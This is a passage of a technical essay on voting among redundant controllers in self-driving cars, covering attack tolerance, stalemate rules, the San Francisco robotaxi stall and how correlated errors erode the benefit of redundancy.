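Platania and colleagues therefore change the program at every restart. The computer starts from a read-only disc and recompiles its software, using a random number to vary how the compiler arranges instructions and memory. The new version does the same job, but an exploit that relied on the old arrangement should fail. They calculated that seven copies, with one restarted each day, would have a 95 per cent chance of staying correct for 30 years. Each copy alone would need only slightly better than an even chance of surviving a year. They left shared flaws out of the model because the compiler produces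 so many variants, and they treated each copy's failure as independent. In the worked example above, a shared flaw that survives recompilation would keep the risk at 0.05 however often the car restarted.

Platania and colleagues note that recompiling does not fix errors in the agreement protocol itself or stop attacks that flood a system with traffic. Recompiling also leaves an AI controller's weights unchanged, so an attacker who deceives the controller through its sensors can do so again after the restart.

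The defence also needs a steady supply of new variants. According to Völp and colleagues, the car must either receive them over the network or compile them itself, and must fall back on its fail-safe if they arrive late. Engineers would also have to show that every variant finishes its work on time, which Völp and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Restarting controllers while the car is driving requires spares. In a system that relies on Byzantine agreement, tolerating f compromised controllers while k others are restarting or otherwise out of action takes 3f + 2k + 1 controllers, or six when f and k are both one. A private car could avoid the need for these spares by restarting its controllers while parked, but a robotaxi spends much more of the day driving.

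Security alerts can trigger a restart before the next scheduled one. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* measures a system partly by its average time-to-recovery, the time from a compromise until recovery starts. It and *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) use a scheme in which a monitor on each computer decides from security alerts when to restart it, while a central program adjusts the number of copies. A car can't add computers during a journey, so the monitors suit it better than the central program does.

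### Stopping the car can take fewer controllers

Under a k-out-of-n vote, an attacker must compromise k controllers to dictate what the car does. To prevent any decision, the attacker must compromise n − k + 1, which leaves fewer than k healthy controllers.

| Voting rule | Compromised controllers needed to dictate | Compromised controllers needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 out of 3 | 2 | 2 |
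| 3 out of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 out of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 out of 5 | 4 | 2 |

The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of controllers, a rule that makes the car harder for an attacker to steer also makes it easier to stop. Stopping the car can cause harm too, as the stalled robotaxis in Wuhan showed.

The table assumes that healthy controllers agree. When they don't, one compromised controller out of three can block a decision. If one healthy controller proposes to overtake a cyclist and the other proposes to wait, the compromised one can support either plan or cause a stalemate. It can't get a third plan of its own past the voter, but if the voter's tolerance is loose, the voter may accept a slightly altered copy of a healthy controller's path and pass on the altered version.

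A compromised controller can also disrupt the others by slowing them down, whatever it votes. Völp and colleagues studied programs that share one processor chip and its cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data. Engineers set deadlines by working out how much each program can slow the others in normal use. But a compromised program can use the cache in the most disruptive pattern possible and make the others miss their deadlines. Running the controllers on separate computers removes this weakness, but running three copies in separate software containers on one computer, as in the Apollo experiment, does not.

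### Targets outside the vote

Adding controllers increases the effort needed to compromise a majority of them, which is c₁ + c₂ in the three-controller car. But a part that every decision passes through is no harder to attack than before, and an attacker will take the easiest route.

The voter is the obvious example, because whoever controls it can ignore the votes. Even if its code is short, it also depends on the software beneath it. Lucchetti and colleagues were concerned about the drivers, the programs that pass commands to the hardware. They sketched three ways to run several copies of the component that puts commands on the car's network. In the simplest, each copy depends on one controller and fails with it. The other two let each copy fail separately but need a third round of communication. The researchers could not test any of the three in a simulator without the hardware.

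The voter's decision still has to pass through the small computers that operate the brakes and steering. A compromised one can ignore a good decision, and even an uncompromised one may act on a command from the wrong sender. Shoker and colleagues note that messages on CAN, the network that many cars use internally, don't identify who sent them. A compromised device with access to the network might therefore pass off its own command as the voter's. A cryptographic signature would expose the forgery, but a classic CAN message carries only 8 bytes, too few for an ordinary signature. Messages in newer versions of CAN carry 64 or 2,048 bytes.

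The update system may be the most valuable target, since it can reach every controller in every car of a fleet. Carmakers sign their updates with a secret key, and the car installs only software with a valid signature. If one key covers all three controllers, whoever steals it can replace all three, however much they differ. Shoker and colleagues propose that several computers in the car check each update and vote on whether to accept it. This guards against a compromised checking computer, but a malicious update signed with the genuine key would pass every check. If the controllers came from separate suppliers with separate keys, an attacker would have to steal two keys to control a majority. Frequent restarts make the problem worse if the clean copies and fresh variants come through the update system, because the car then reinstalls whatever that system supplies.

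## What should the car do when its controllers disagree?

Controllers can disagree even when they are all working properly, so a car that relies on voting also needs a rule for stalemates. Designers have proposed several, but some remove part of the protection that voting was meant to provide.

### How a vote ends in stalemate

Four controllers can tie two against two, and three can tie one against one while the third restarts. An odd number of controllers prevents ties only if there are just two options. Gao, Wen and Machida's *Safety-Aware Weighted Voting for N-version Traffic Sign Recognition System* gives the example of three image classifiers that report classes A, B and C, which leaves a majority vote without an output. Five classifiers can also tie, with two votes for one class, two for another and one for a third.

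A plurality vote takes the most common answer even if it has less than half the votes. If five classifiers answer 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a plurality vote picks 1, while a majority vote would reject all the answers. But in a system built to survive two faults, the two classifiers that answered 1 may be the faulty ones.

Healthy controllers can also choose different safe manoeuvres. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which presents the Daruma architecture, describes one channel that steers left around an obstacle while another steers right.

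Giving every controller the same exact rule for choosing does not prevent this when the rule compares calculated numbers, as Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so two correct programs that calculate the same quantity in different ways can get slightly different results. If the rule is to overtake a cyclist only when the gap in oncoming traffic is at least 80 metres, one controller might calculate 80.01 metres and propose pulling out, while another calculates 79.99 and proposes braking. Neither controller is faulty, yet their proposals are too far apart for any sensible tolerance to count them as the same.

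Rounding only changes where the controllers disagree. If both round to the nearest metre, 79.99 and 80.01 both become 80, but 79.49 and 79.51 become 79 and 80. In conventional software the differences between controllers are tiny, so these disagreements should be rare. But two separately trained networks may place the same oncoming car a metre or two apart, so they can disagree whenever the gap is within a metre or two of the threshold.

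### Why the voter can't split the difference

When three sensors give slightly different readings of the same speed, the average is usually a good estimate. Aircraft flight controls commonly use the middle value instead, because one wild reading can't shift it far. Both methods work because healthy readings cluster around a single true value. Safe driving plans often pass an obstacle on opposite sides, so a plan between them could hit it.

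Suppose a fallen tree blocks the middle of a wide road, and three healthy controllers each propose a safe way to deal with it.

| | Position when the car reaches the tree | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 2 metres to the left | 30 km/h |
| Controller B | 2 metres to the right | 40 km/h |
| Controller C | centre, stopped just short of the tree | 0 km/h |
| Middle value of each column | centre | 30 km/h |

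Averaging A's and B's positions sends the car straight into the tree. So does taking the middle value in each column, which combines the position from C's plan to stop with the speed from A's plan to go round the tree. The car then hits the tree at 30 km/h, which none of the three controllers proposed.

Strict majority votes are a little safer. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so if the car takes separate majority votes on steering and speed, at least one controller proposed the winning combination. This is no longer guaranteed if the car also votes on a third question, such as whether to go before or after an oncoming car. Each of three controllers can then be outvoted on a different question, which again produces a plan that nobody proposed.

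### Deciding before the deadline

Choosing one complete plan avoids such mixtures, but it takes time, and a designer can't fully guarantee that the car will choose by a deadline. Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no physical device can always make a discrete choice, such as left or right, from a continuously varying input within a fixed time. He illustrates this with an old puzzle about a donkey that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

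The argument assumes only continuity. One bale is at position 0, the other is at position 1, and the donkey starts somewhere between them. Its position after an hour depends continuously on where it started, so a very small change in the start makes only a small change in the result. A donkey that starts at either bale is still there after an hour. A continuous function can't get from 0 to 1 without passing through the values in between, so there must be starting points from which the donkey is still between the bales after an hour. The same is true for any other length of time, however the donkey decides.

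Lamport applies this to a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road. If the driver doesn't slow down, the car must hit the tree from some starting positions. A driver who can stop can always avoid the crash by slowing down according to how close the car will come to the tree, but might then sit in front of it, undecided. Telling the driver to stop whenever undecided doesn't avoid the principle, because the driver must then decide whether he is undecided. A rule chosen in advance, such as always passing on the right, removes the decision, but it makes no sense when the tree is at the right-hand edge of the road.

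This problem is manageable in the voter's own circuits. Computers mostly work with discrete inputs, and the difficulty appears when they react to an outside event that isn't synchronised with their clock. A voter with a deadline faces this in every cycle, because a proposal may arrive just as the deadline passes. Lamport explains that in a well-designed circuit the chance of still being undecided falls exponentially with time, so a small extra delay makes it negligible.

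The car as a whole is harder to protect because its controllers choose again many times a second. Near the balance point, small changes in the camera image may swing the vote back and forth between left and right, so the car keeps heading for the tree even though every vote finishes on time. Designers can make this less likely by having the car keep to its chosen side unless the other becomes clearly better, though the same problem can arise at the threshold for "clearly better". Slowing down early helps more, because it gives the car longer to settle on a side.

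### Ways out of a stalemate

In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ask what a car should do when two different channels disagree. They note that the safety reports General Motors and Waymo had published by then gave little detail on this. The simplest answer is to stop, because nobody has to work out which controller is right, but Törngren and colleagues point out that stopping could be very risky in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel.

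Stopping the car when there is no majority also helps an attacker who only wants to stop it. If one of three controllers is compromised, it can prevent a majority whenever the two healthy ones disagree.

A second option is to keep following the last plan the controllers agreed on. The car can do this for a short time because planners work out a path several seconds ahead. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), this is the first of three fallback steps. If the last plan is no longer suitable or safe, the car follows a separate fail-safe path, and if that fails too, it makes an emergency stop. In a driving simulator, this arrangement kept the car's commands stable even when its planner had a high probability of producing broken paths. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) allows a car whose planner runs out of time to reuse its previous solution only if the car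 is still close to the position predicted in that solution.

An old plan soon goes out of date because other people keep moving. At 50 km/h the car covers 7 metres in half a second, and a child may have stepped off the kerb in that time. This method therefore suits stalemates that last a few cycles. A compromised controller can keep blocking the vote until the plan runs out, so the attacker still stops the car, but a few seconds later. The precomputed fail-safes that Völp and Verissimo propose at least give the car somewhere safe to stop.

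The last step in such a sequence is usually the least checked. The emergency stop in *Better Safe Than Sorry* skips verification, so it has to be simple and predictable. The system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) brakes when none of its candidate paths passes its checks, but the paper says this braking lacks the assurance of a verified plan. The car needs one action that no check can block, or it might be left with none. An attacker who can make every other plan fail its checks can trigger that action at will.

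With a fixed order of priority, the designers rank the controllers in advance, and in a stalemate the car follows the highest-ranked one instead of stopping. This works well when healthy controllers are split between two safe plans, because either plan will do. But if an attacker compromises the top-ranked controller, the attacker can choose the car's plan whenever the other two disagree.

Some designs reduce this risk by checking whether a plan is safe instead of whether it matches another plan. Daruma can check each channel's planned path against the other channels' picture of the scene. Passing on the left and passing on the right then both count as safe, and the car doesn't need to stop. In *The Safety Shell* (2023), a preferred channel drives while the others assess its path, and the car switches to another channel if the risk looks too high. The car delays the switch when there is time,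 so that the preferred channel can correct itself and the others can withdraw a false alarm. *The Safety Shell* argues that this leads to fewer emergency manoeuvres than a design that can only stop. Mobileye's design, which has a main controller, a checker and a fallback, also checks plans. But these designs depend on accurate assessments, and a compromised channel can report an obstacle in every path except its own.

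The remaining option is to give some controllers' votes more weight than others. In Gao and colleagues' version, the weights add up to 1 and the answer with the largest total wins. They suggest giving more weight to models whose mistakes are less dangerous. For example, they put reading a 60 km/h sign as 120 in their most severe category and reading a stop sign as a general danger sign in the harmless one. They warn that suitable weights are hard to determine and that weighting can give one voter too much influence.

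With three controllers, weighted voting adds little to majority voting. If the weights are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, any two controllers that agree outweigh the third. The weights matter only when all three disagree, and then the first controller wins, so the result is the same as majority voting with a fixed order as the tie-break. If one weight is above 0.5, that controller wins every vote regardless of the other two.

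Soft voting adds up the probabilities that the controllers assign to each answer. Suppose three controllers put the chance that an object is a person at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.95. A simple majority vote would decide, two to one, that the object is not a person. The probabilities add up to 1.75 for a person and 1.25 against, so soft voting classifies the object as a person. This method can let a confident minority outvote the majority, but Gao and colleagues note that a model can be very confident and wrong. A compromised controller can also report complete certainty every time.

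| What the car does in a stalemate | What an attacker can do with one compromised controller out of three |
|---|---|
| Stops | Stop the car whenever the two healthy controllers disagree |
| Keeps the last agreed plan | Stop the car if the disagreement outlasts the plan |
| Follows a fixed order, or weights with none above 0.5 | If the controller ranks first, choose any action, including a stop, whenever the healthy two disagree; otherwise only choose between their plans |
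| Adds up probabilities | Win by reporting certainty, sometimes even when the healthy two agree |

If the car's rule is to stop when its controllers disagree, an attacker may be able to stop it without compromising any of them. Something ambiguous at the roadside can be enough to make healthy controllers disagree.

### What stopping cost in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Waymo (2026) told the California regulator in a filing that a car may first ask a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and that it waits until it gets an answer. Nobody has reported that the cars' onboard controllers disagreed, but asking a human is another way to settle a doubt the car can't settle itself, and the outage showed that a slow answer can leave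 the car waiting.

The system worked most of the time. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 pm, the number of requests rose far above normal, and cars began waiting at intersections for replies. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 per cent of those stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says ordinary traffic and other causes accounted for some of the stops, so the total overstates the problem with dark signals.

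SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a later city hearing, reports "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", but this figure seems to count stops rather than cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times.

The city's transport agency documented the harm in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stalled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building, and a public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate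 from those of the power cut, and that its staff were too busy to record everything.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Waiting a few seconds for a human is sensible when one car meets one dark traffic light. The power cut caused the same uncertainty in hundreds of cars at once, and their requests overloaded the remote workers. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the operator deals with each car separately. Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars request confirmation less often.

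Regulators may well judge a stop by its effect on the city. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. After the stoppage in Wuhan three months later, China suspended new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). A designer who treats stopping as harmless will choose it too often. The opposite mistake is to let the car drive on because most of its controllers detect no problem.

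### Four see a bag and one sees a person

In deVadoss and Artzt's plastic-bag example, whether the car should drive on depends on how likely the object is to be a person. We can work out the answer by assuming some figures.

Suppose that 1 per cent of objects that look like this are people and the rest are bags. Each controller misses a person 10 per cent of the time and takes a bag for a person 5 per cent of the time. The fifth controller reports a person and the other four report a bag. If the errors are independent, the probability of these reports is

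- 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00009 if the object is a person, and
- 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.041 if it is a bag.

Each has to be multiplied by how common that kind of object is. The chance that the object is a person is then

(0.01 × 0.00009) / (0.01 × 0.00009 + 0.99 × 0.041) ≈ 0.00002,

or about 0.002 per cent. That is one in 45,000, and the majority looks very trustworthy.

Now suppose that the first four controllers share a blind spot. They learned from the same images, perhaps, and those images contained nobody crouching on the road in dark clothes. In 2 per cent of encounters with a person, all four miss the person together. In the other 98 per cent, their errors are independent as before. The probability that all four miss a person rises from 0.0001 to

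0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.02,

which is about 200 times higher. The chance that the object is a person rises by about the same factor, to 0.45 per cent, or one in 220. The vote is still four to one.

A chance of 0.45 per cent is still small, and a car that brakes at this point will nearly always be braking for a bag. Whether it should do so depends on the costs. Let a needless stop cost 1 and hitting a person cost C. If p is the chance of a person, driving on has an expected cost of p × C and braking has an expected cost of 1 − p. Braking is better when

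p > 1 / (C + 1).

A needless stop can cause harm, since a driver behind may run into the car, but most people would say that hitting a person is thousands of times worse. If it is 10,000 times worse (C = 10,000), the car should brake whenever the chance of a person is above about 0.01 per cent. At that threshold, it should drive on if the four controllers' errors are independent and brake if they share the blind spot. The blind spot changes the right decision for any C between about 220 and 45,000.

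A majority rule gives equal weight to missing a person and stopping needlessly, because avoiding either error takes the same number of votes. Designers can change this by requiring fewer reports of a person before the car brakes. The following table uses the same assumed figures.

| Reports of a person needed before the car brakes | Bags that cause needless braking | People missed, independent errors | People missed, shared blind spot |
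|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of the five | 0.1% | 0.86% | 2.8% |
| Any two | 2.3% | 0.05% | 2.0% |
| Any one | 23% | 0.001% | 0.20% |
| The fifth controller's, or any two of the others' | 6.3% | 0.04% | 0.24% |

Lowering the threshold from three reports to two prevents about 95 per cent of the misses if the errors are independent, but little more than a quarter if the first four controllers share the blind spot. When those four all miss someone, only the fifth can report the person, and the car does not brake if the rule requires two reports. With C at 10,000, the best of the three simple thresholds is two reports if the errors are independent and one if the four share the blind spot. But braking for any single report means braking for almost a quarter of all bags, which passengers and other drivers would hardly tolerate.

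The rule in the last row does better. It acts on a lone report only if it comes from the fifth controller, the one without the blind spot. The car then brakes needlessly for 6.3 per cent of bags instead of 23 per cent, while the share of people missed rises only from 0.20 to 0.24 per cent. The rule singles out the fifth controller mainly because it fails on different occasions from the others. It is only slightly more accurate, with a miss rate of 10 per cent against just under 12 per cent for each of the others, including the blind spot. Weights based on each controller's own record would therefore be almost the same for all five. To find out which controller's lone reports matter, the designers have to count how often the controllers miss the same people.

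A rule that brakes on one report also lets an attacker who compromises one controller brake the car at will. To limit the damage, the car could slow down gently on a lone report and brake hard only if a second controller agrees or the report persists as the car gets closer. Slowing down is much less disruptive than an emergency stop, so it is justified even when a person is much less likely to be there, and it gives the controllers more time to classify the object. But more images from the same cameras may not help the four controllers with the blind spot. If the fifth keeps reporting a person while the others keep reporting a bag, the car shouldn't treat each new frame as four more independent votes for driving on.

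## How much protection is left when errors are correlated?

In the plastic-bag example, a blind spot affecting 2 per cent of encounters made it about 200 times more likely that four controllers would all miss a person. Real controllers fail together more often than chance predicts for many reasons at once, and rarely because of a single, well-defined blind spot. Engineers summarise this overlap with the error correlation ρ, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when errors are independent. Even a small positive correlation removes most of the protection calculated by assuming independence.

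### When two controllers fail together

Suppose that two controllers each fail on a given occasion with probability p. If their errors were independent, both would fail with probability p². The error correlation takes the difference between the actual probability and p², and divides it by p(1 − p), the largest value the difference can have:

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

Rearranging this gives the chance of a joint failure:

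P(both fail) = ρp(1 − p) + p².

If ρ is 0, only p² is left. If ρ is 1, the result is p, and the second controller adds nothing.

Suppose each controller fails with probability p = 0.0001 and their failures have correlation ρ = 0.01. Independent controllers would fail together with probability p² = 0.00000001. The correlation adds about 0.000001, so these two fail together about 100 times as often. A correlation of 0.01, negligible in most fields, matters here because failures are so rare. When one controller fails, the other also fails about once in 100 times, compared with once in 10,000 if they were independent. For small p, ρ is roughly the share of one controller's failures in which the other also fails.

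Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving the controllers. If engineers cut p to 0.00001 and ρ stays at 0.01, joint failures become ten times rarer, compared with a hundred times rarer if errors were independent.

A two-out-of-three vote fails when any two controllers fail. If q is the chance that both controllers in a given pair fail and t is the chance that all three fail, the vote fails with probability 3q − 2t, because adding up the three pairs counts each triple failure three times. The correlation determines q but not t. In the example, the vote fails between 1 and 3 times in a million, depending on t, compared with 0.03 times in a million if failures were independent.

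### Scenes that are hard for every controller

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why errors can be correlated even if the teams that built the controllers shared nothing. They considered all the programs that programmers might write to one specification, and let θ(x) be the share that fail on input x. They modeled independent development as picking each version at random from that population.

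On any one input, two such versions do fail independently, each with probability θ(x). Across all inputs they don't, because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, put the intuition this way: if the first version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the second is more likely to fail too. The chance that both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs, which works out as

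P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ,

where p is the average of θ. The variance measures how much the difficulty differs from input to input. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice the failures of versions picked this way are positively correlated.

The same reasoning applies to driving if θ(x) is the share of the controllers a developer might have trained that fail in scene x. Suppose that 99 per cent of scenes are easy, with a failure chance of 0.0001, and 1 per cent are hard, with a failure chance of 0.5. One controller then fails in

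0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0051,

or 0.51 per cent of scenes. Voting among three controllers almost eliminates failures in the easy scenes. In the hard scenes it changes nothing, as always when the failure chance is 0.5. The majority therefore fails in 0.50 per cent of scenes. Someone who knew only the average failure rate and assumed independence would expect 0.008 per cent, which is about 64 times too low. The correlation between any two of these controllers is 0.49, although nobody gave them a common flaw.

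The result depends heavily on how hard the hard scenes are.

| Failure chance in the hard scenes | One controller fails | Majority of three fails | Majority of five fails | Majority of a very large number fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.028% | 0.009% | almost never |
| 0.4 | 0.41% | 0.35% | 0.32% | almost never |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 0.6 | 0.61% | 0.65% | 0.68% | 1.00% |

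*Percentages are shares of all scenes, easy and hard together.*

In the last row, voting makes the car worse. Most controllers are wrong in a typical hard scene, so the vote overrules the few that are right, and it does so more reliably as controllers are added. This happens even though each controller in that row is right in more than 99 per cent of scenes. Eckhardt and Lee also constructed a mixed case in which adding versions helped up to a total of seven and did harm after that.

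They thought a milder pattern was more typical. In their main illustration, no input makes more than a tenth of the versions fail, and a single version fails on 0.02 per cent of inputs. Five versions voting together fail about a hundred times less often than one, whereas they would fail more than 100,000 times less often if their failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough under independence. They had to invent these figures, because there was almost no data on how the proportion of versions that fail varies from input to input in real software.

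The experiment in which Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that program versions fail independently gives some idea of how much protection remains in practice. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it compared 27 versions of one program on a million test cases. On average, a two-out-of-three vote was about ten times more reliable than a single version. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of the particular three that a carmaker has installed.

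### Making different scenes hard

Eckhardt and Lee drew every version from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if developers deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and for methods A and B

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

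The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two versions fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

Suppose developers build three controllers in different ways. Each fails half the time in a different 1 per cent of scenes, and with probability 0.0001 in all others. Each controller still fails in 0.51 per cent of scenes, as before. But when one fails in a scene that is hard for it, the other two almost always outvote it, so the majority fails in only 0.0003 per cent of scenes. The figure would be 0.008 per cent if the controllers failed independently, and it was 0.50 per cent when all three had the same hard scenes.

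Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify relying on negative covariance, because proving it would take many versions built by each method, which no real project has. In a system that fails only when both versions fail, they still expect versions built by different methods to do better than versions built by the same method, provided the methods are about equally good.

Even that advice can be wrong for a two-out-of-three vote. Suppose that low sun, heavy spray and roadworks each make up 1 per cent of scenes. Controller A fails in low sun and in spray, B in spray and in roadworks, and C in roadworks and in low sun, so each controller fails in 2 per cent of scenes. Each condition makes two controllers fail, so the majority fails in 3 per cent. Three identical copies of A would fail in only 2 per cent, even though their errors are perfectly correlated and the diverse controllers'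 errors have a correlation of 0.49. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mixture for this kind of vote.

### How many votes are five controllers worth?

Pollsters who interview several people from the same household learn less than they would from the same number of strangers. They correct for this with a formula that also applies to controllers:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

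The variance of the average vote measures how much that average varies by chance. For n independent votes, it is 1/n of a single vote's variance. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, it is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number of votes is how many independent votes would give the same variance, which is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Five controllers with a correlation of 0.6 therefore count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent controllers.

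| Error correlation | Three controllers count as | Five count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The effective number of independent controllers can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Adding controllers averages out their independent errors but not the errors they share, which appear in every vote. At a correlation of 0.6, a sixth controller raises the effective number from 1.47 to 1.50 but needs as much computing power as the first.

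A better way of combining the votes can't fully remove shared errors either. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that if a hidden difficulty affects every language model in a group, even the best possible rule leaves some errors, however many models take part. If each model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the correlation between their hidden scores is 0.6, the group is still wrong about 5 per cent of the time. This correlation is not the same number as ρ.

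The effective number does not measure safety. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that it doesn't determine how much a majority vote gains, because that depends on how often shared errors make more than half the controllers wrong. In the low-sun example, the three controllers count as 1.5 votes, yet together they fail more often than one of them alone. The effective number can also make a group look less safe than it is. In the first row of the hard-scenes table, the correlation is about 0.09, so the effective number never exceeds 11, but a large enough group would still almost never fail.

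Recent tests of language models show how little a vote can add when correlations are high. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of three trading signals, which makes them worth 1.03 votes. The majority was right 59.9 per cent of the time, where independence predicted 64.9. The paper also gives a formula for the majority of three, for the case in which difficulty follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With p as the failure rate, the majority fails with probability

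p(p + ρ(1 − p))(3 − 2p + ρ(2p − 1)) / (1 + ρ).

For p = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.01 this comes to 3 in a million, the top of the range calculated earlier.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. None of these models drives a car, but the results show that a vote can be less accurate than the best single model even when at least one model nearly always has the right answer.

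### What independence would save in testing

Independent errors would also greatly reduce the amount of testing carmakers need to do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argued that nearly independent sensing subsystems and a two-out-of-three majority could cut the number of test examples from about a billion to about 100,000. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) examined how far such reductions depend on independence.

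Gottschalk and colleagues began with the cost of testing a car's perception directly. German roads in 2019 had about one death per 250 million kilometres, or 25 billion camera images at one image every 10 metres. To be 95 per cent confident of matching the human rate, testers need to cover about three times the distance per death without a fatal failure. Gottschalk and colleagues also assumed that people will expect an automated car to be at least ten times safer than a human driver, and that perception errors may account for only half of the remaining risk. The test then requires 1.5 trillion images from 15 billion kilometres of driving. Labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year. These figures use their most favourable assumptions, and the least favourable give 23,000 trillion images.

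Now suppose two independent subsystems watch the road, and the car is in danger only if both fail. The target for the whole car is one failure in 5 billion kilometres. Since the two failure probabilities multiply, each subsystem needs to meet only the square root of that target, about one failure in 70,000 kilometres. Testing both to that standard takes 52 million images, which reduces the number of images needed by a factor of almost 29,000.

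With a correlation ρ of 0.01, most of the saving disappears. For small p, the chance of a joint failure is roughly ρp + p², and the first term now dominates. Each subsystem must fail no more than once in 50 million kilometres, which is only 100 times easier than the target for the whole car. The test then needs at least 15 billion images, or 37 billion after allowing for a separate test of each subsystem, which reduces the saving to about 40 times. To keep most of the original saving, ρ would have to be around 0.00001.

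Adding a third subsystem doesn't make the plan workable. When all three must fail to endanger the car, the test would need only 1.5 million images if failures were independent, but it needs 5 billion with correlations of 0.01. A two-out-of-three vote is even harder to justify, because two failures are enough to defeat it.

A carmaker that claims its own subsystems have a correlation far below 0.01 would have to prove it. The uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, showing that ρ is as low as the plan requires would take at least 13.5 billion kilometres, compared with 15 billion for testing the whole car directly. The two figures are close because evidence about correlation comes mainly from joint failures, which are the same rare events that the direct test has to wait for.

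Part of the cost is labelling, and engineers have looked for ways to avoid it. In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) estimated the reliability of redundant sensors from Waymo data without using labels. Some of their estimates came close, but the results were sensitive to the method's parameters. Even a reliable method would save only the labelling, since the car would still have to drive the distance.

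### Correlations near 0.6 in small networks

Gottschalk and colleagues then measured how correlated neural networks are. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters, and other pairs to sort tiny colour photographs into ten classes. Within each pair, they varied the training images, the architecture and the method of setting the initial weights.

| | Letters | Photographs |
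|---|---|---|
| Correlation, same training images | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Correlation, no training images in common | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Average accuracy, same training images | 91% | 72% |
| Average accuracy, no training images in common | 90% | 66% |

Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference to the correlation. Using separate training images reduced it the most, but it stayed far above 0.01, a level that had already made the testing plan unworkable.

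In a further test, five networks trained separately on the letters had an average correlation of 0.67. Each was right about 91 per cent of the time, and a majority of them were right 92 per cent of the time. With five independent networks of the same accuracy, a majority would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time.

The researchers also checked whether difficulty explained the correlation, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest. They sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most uncertain group the correlation fell to roughly 0.25 to 0.45, depending on the pair, which is still too high for the errors to count as independent. In the most confident group it was close to 1, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too. This is a problem for soft voting, which gives confident answers more influence.

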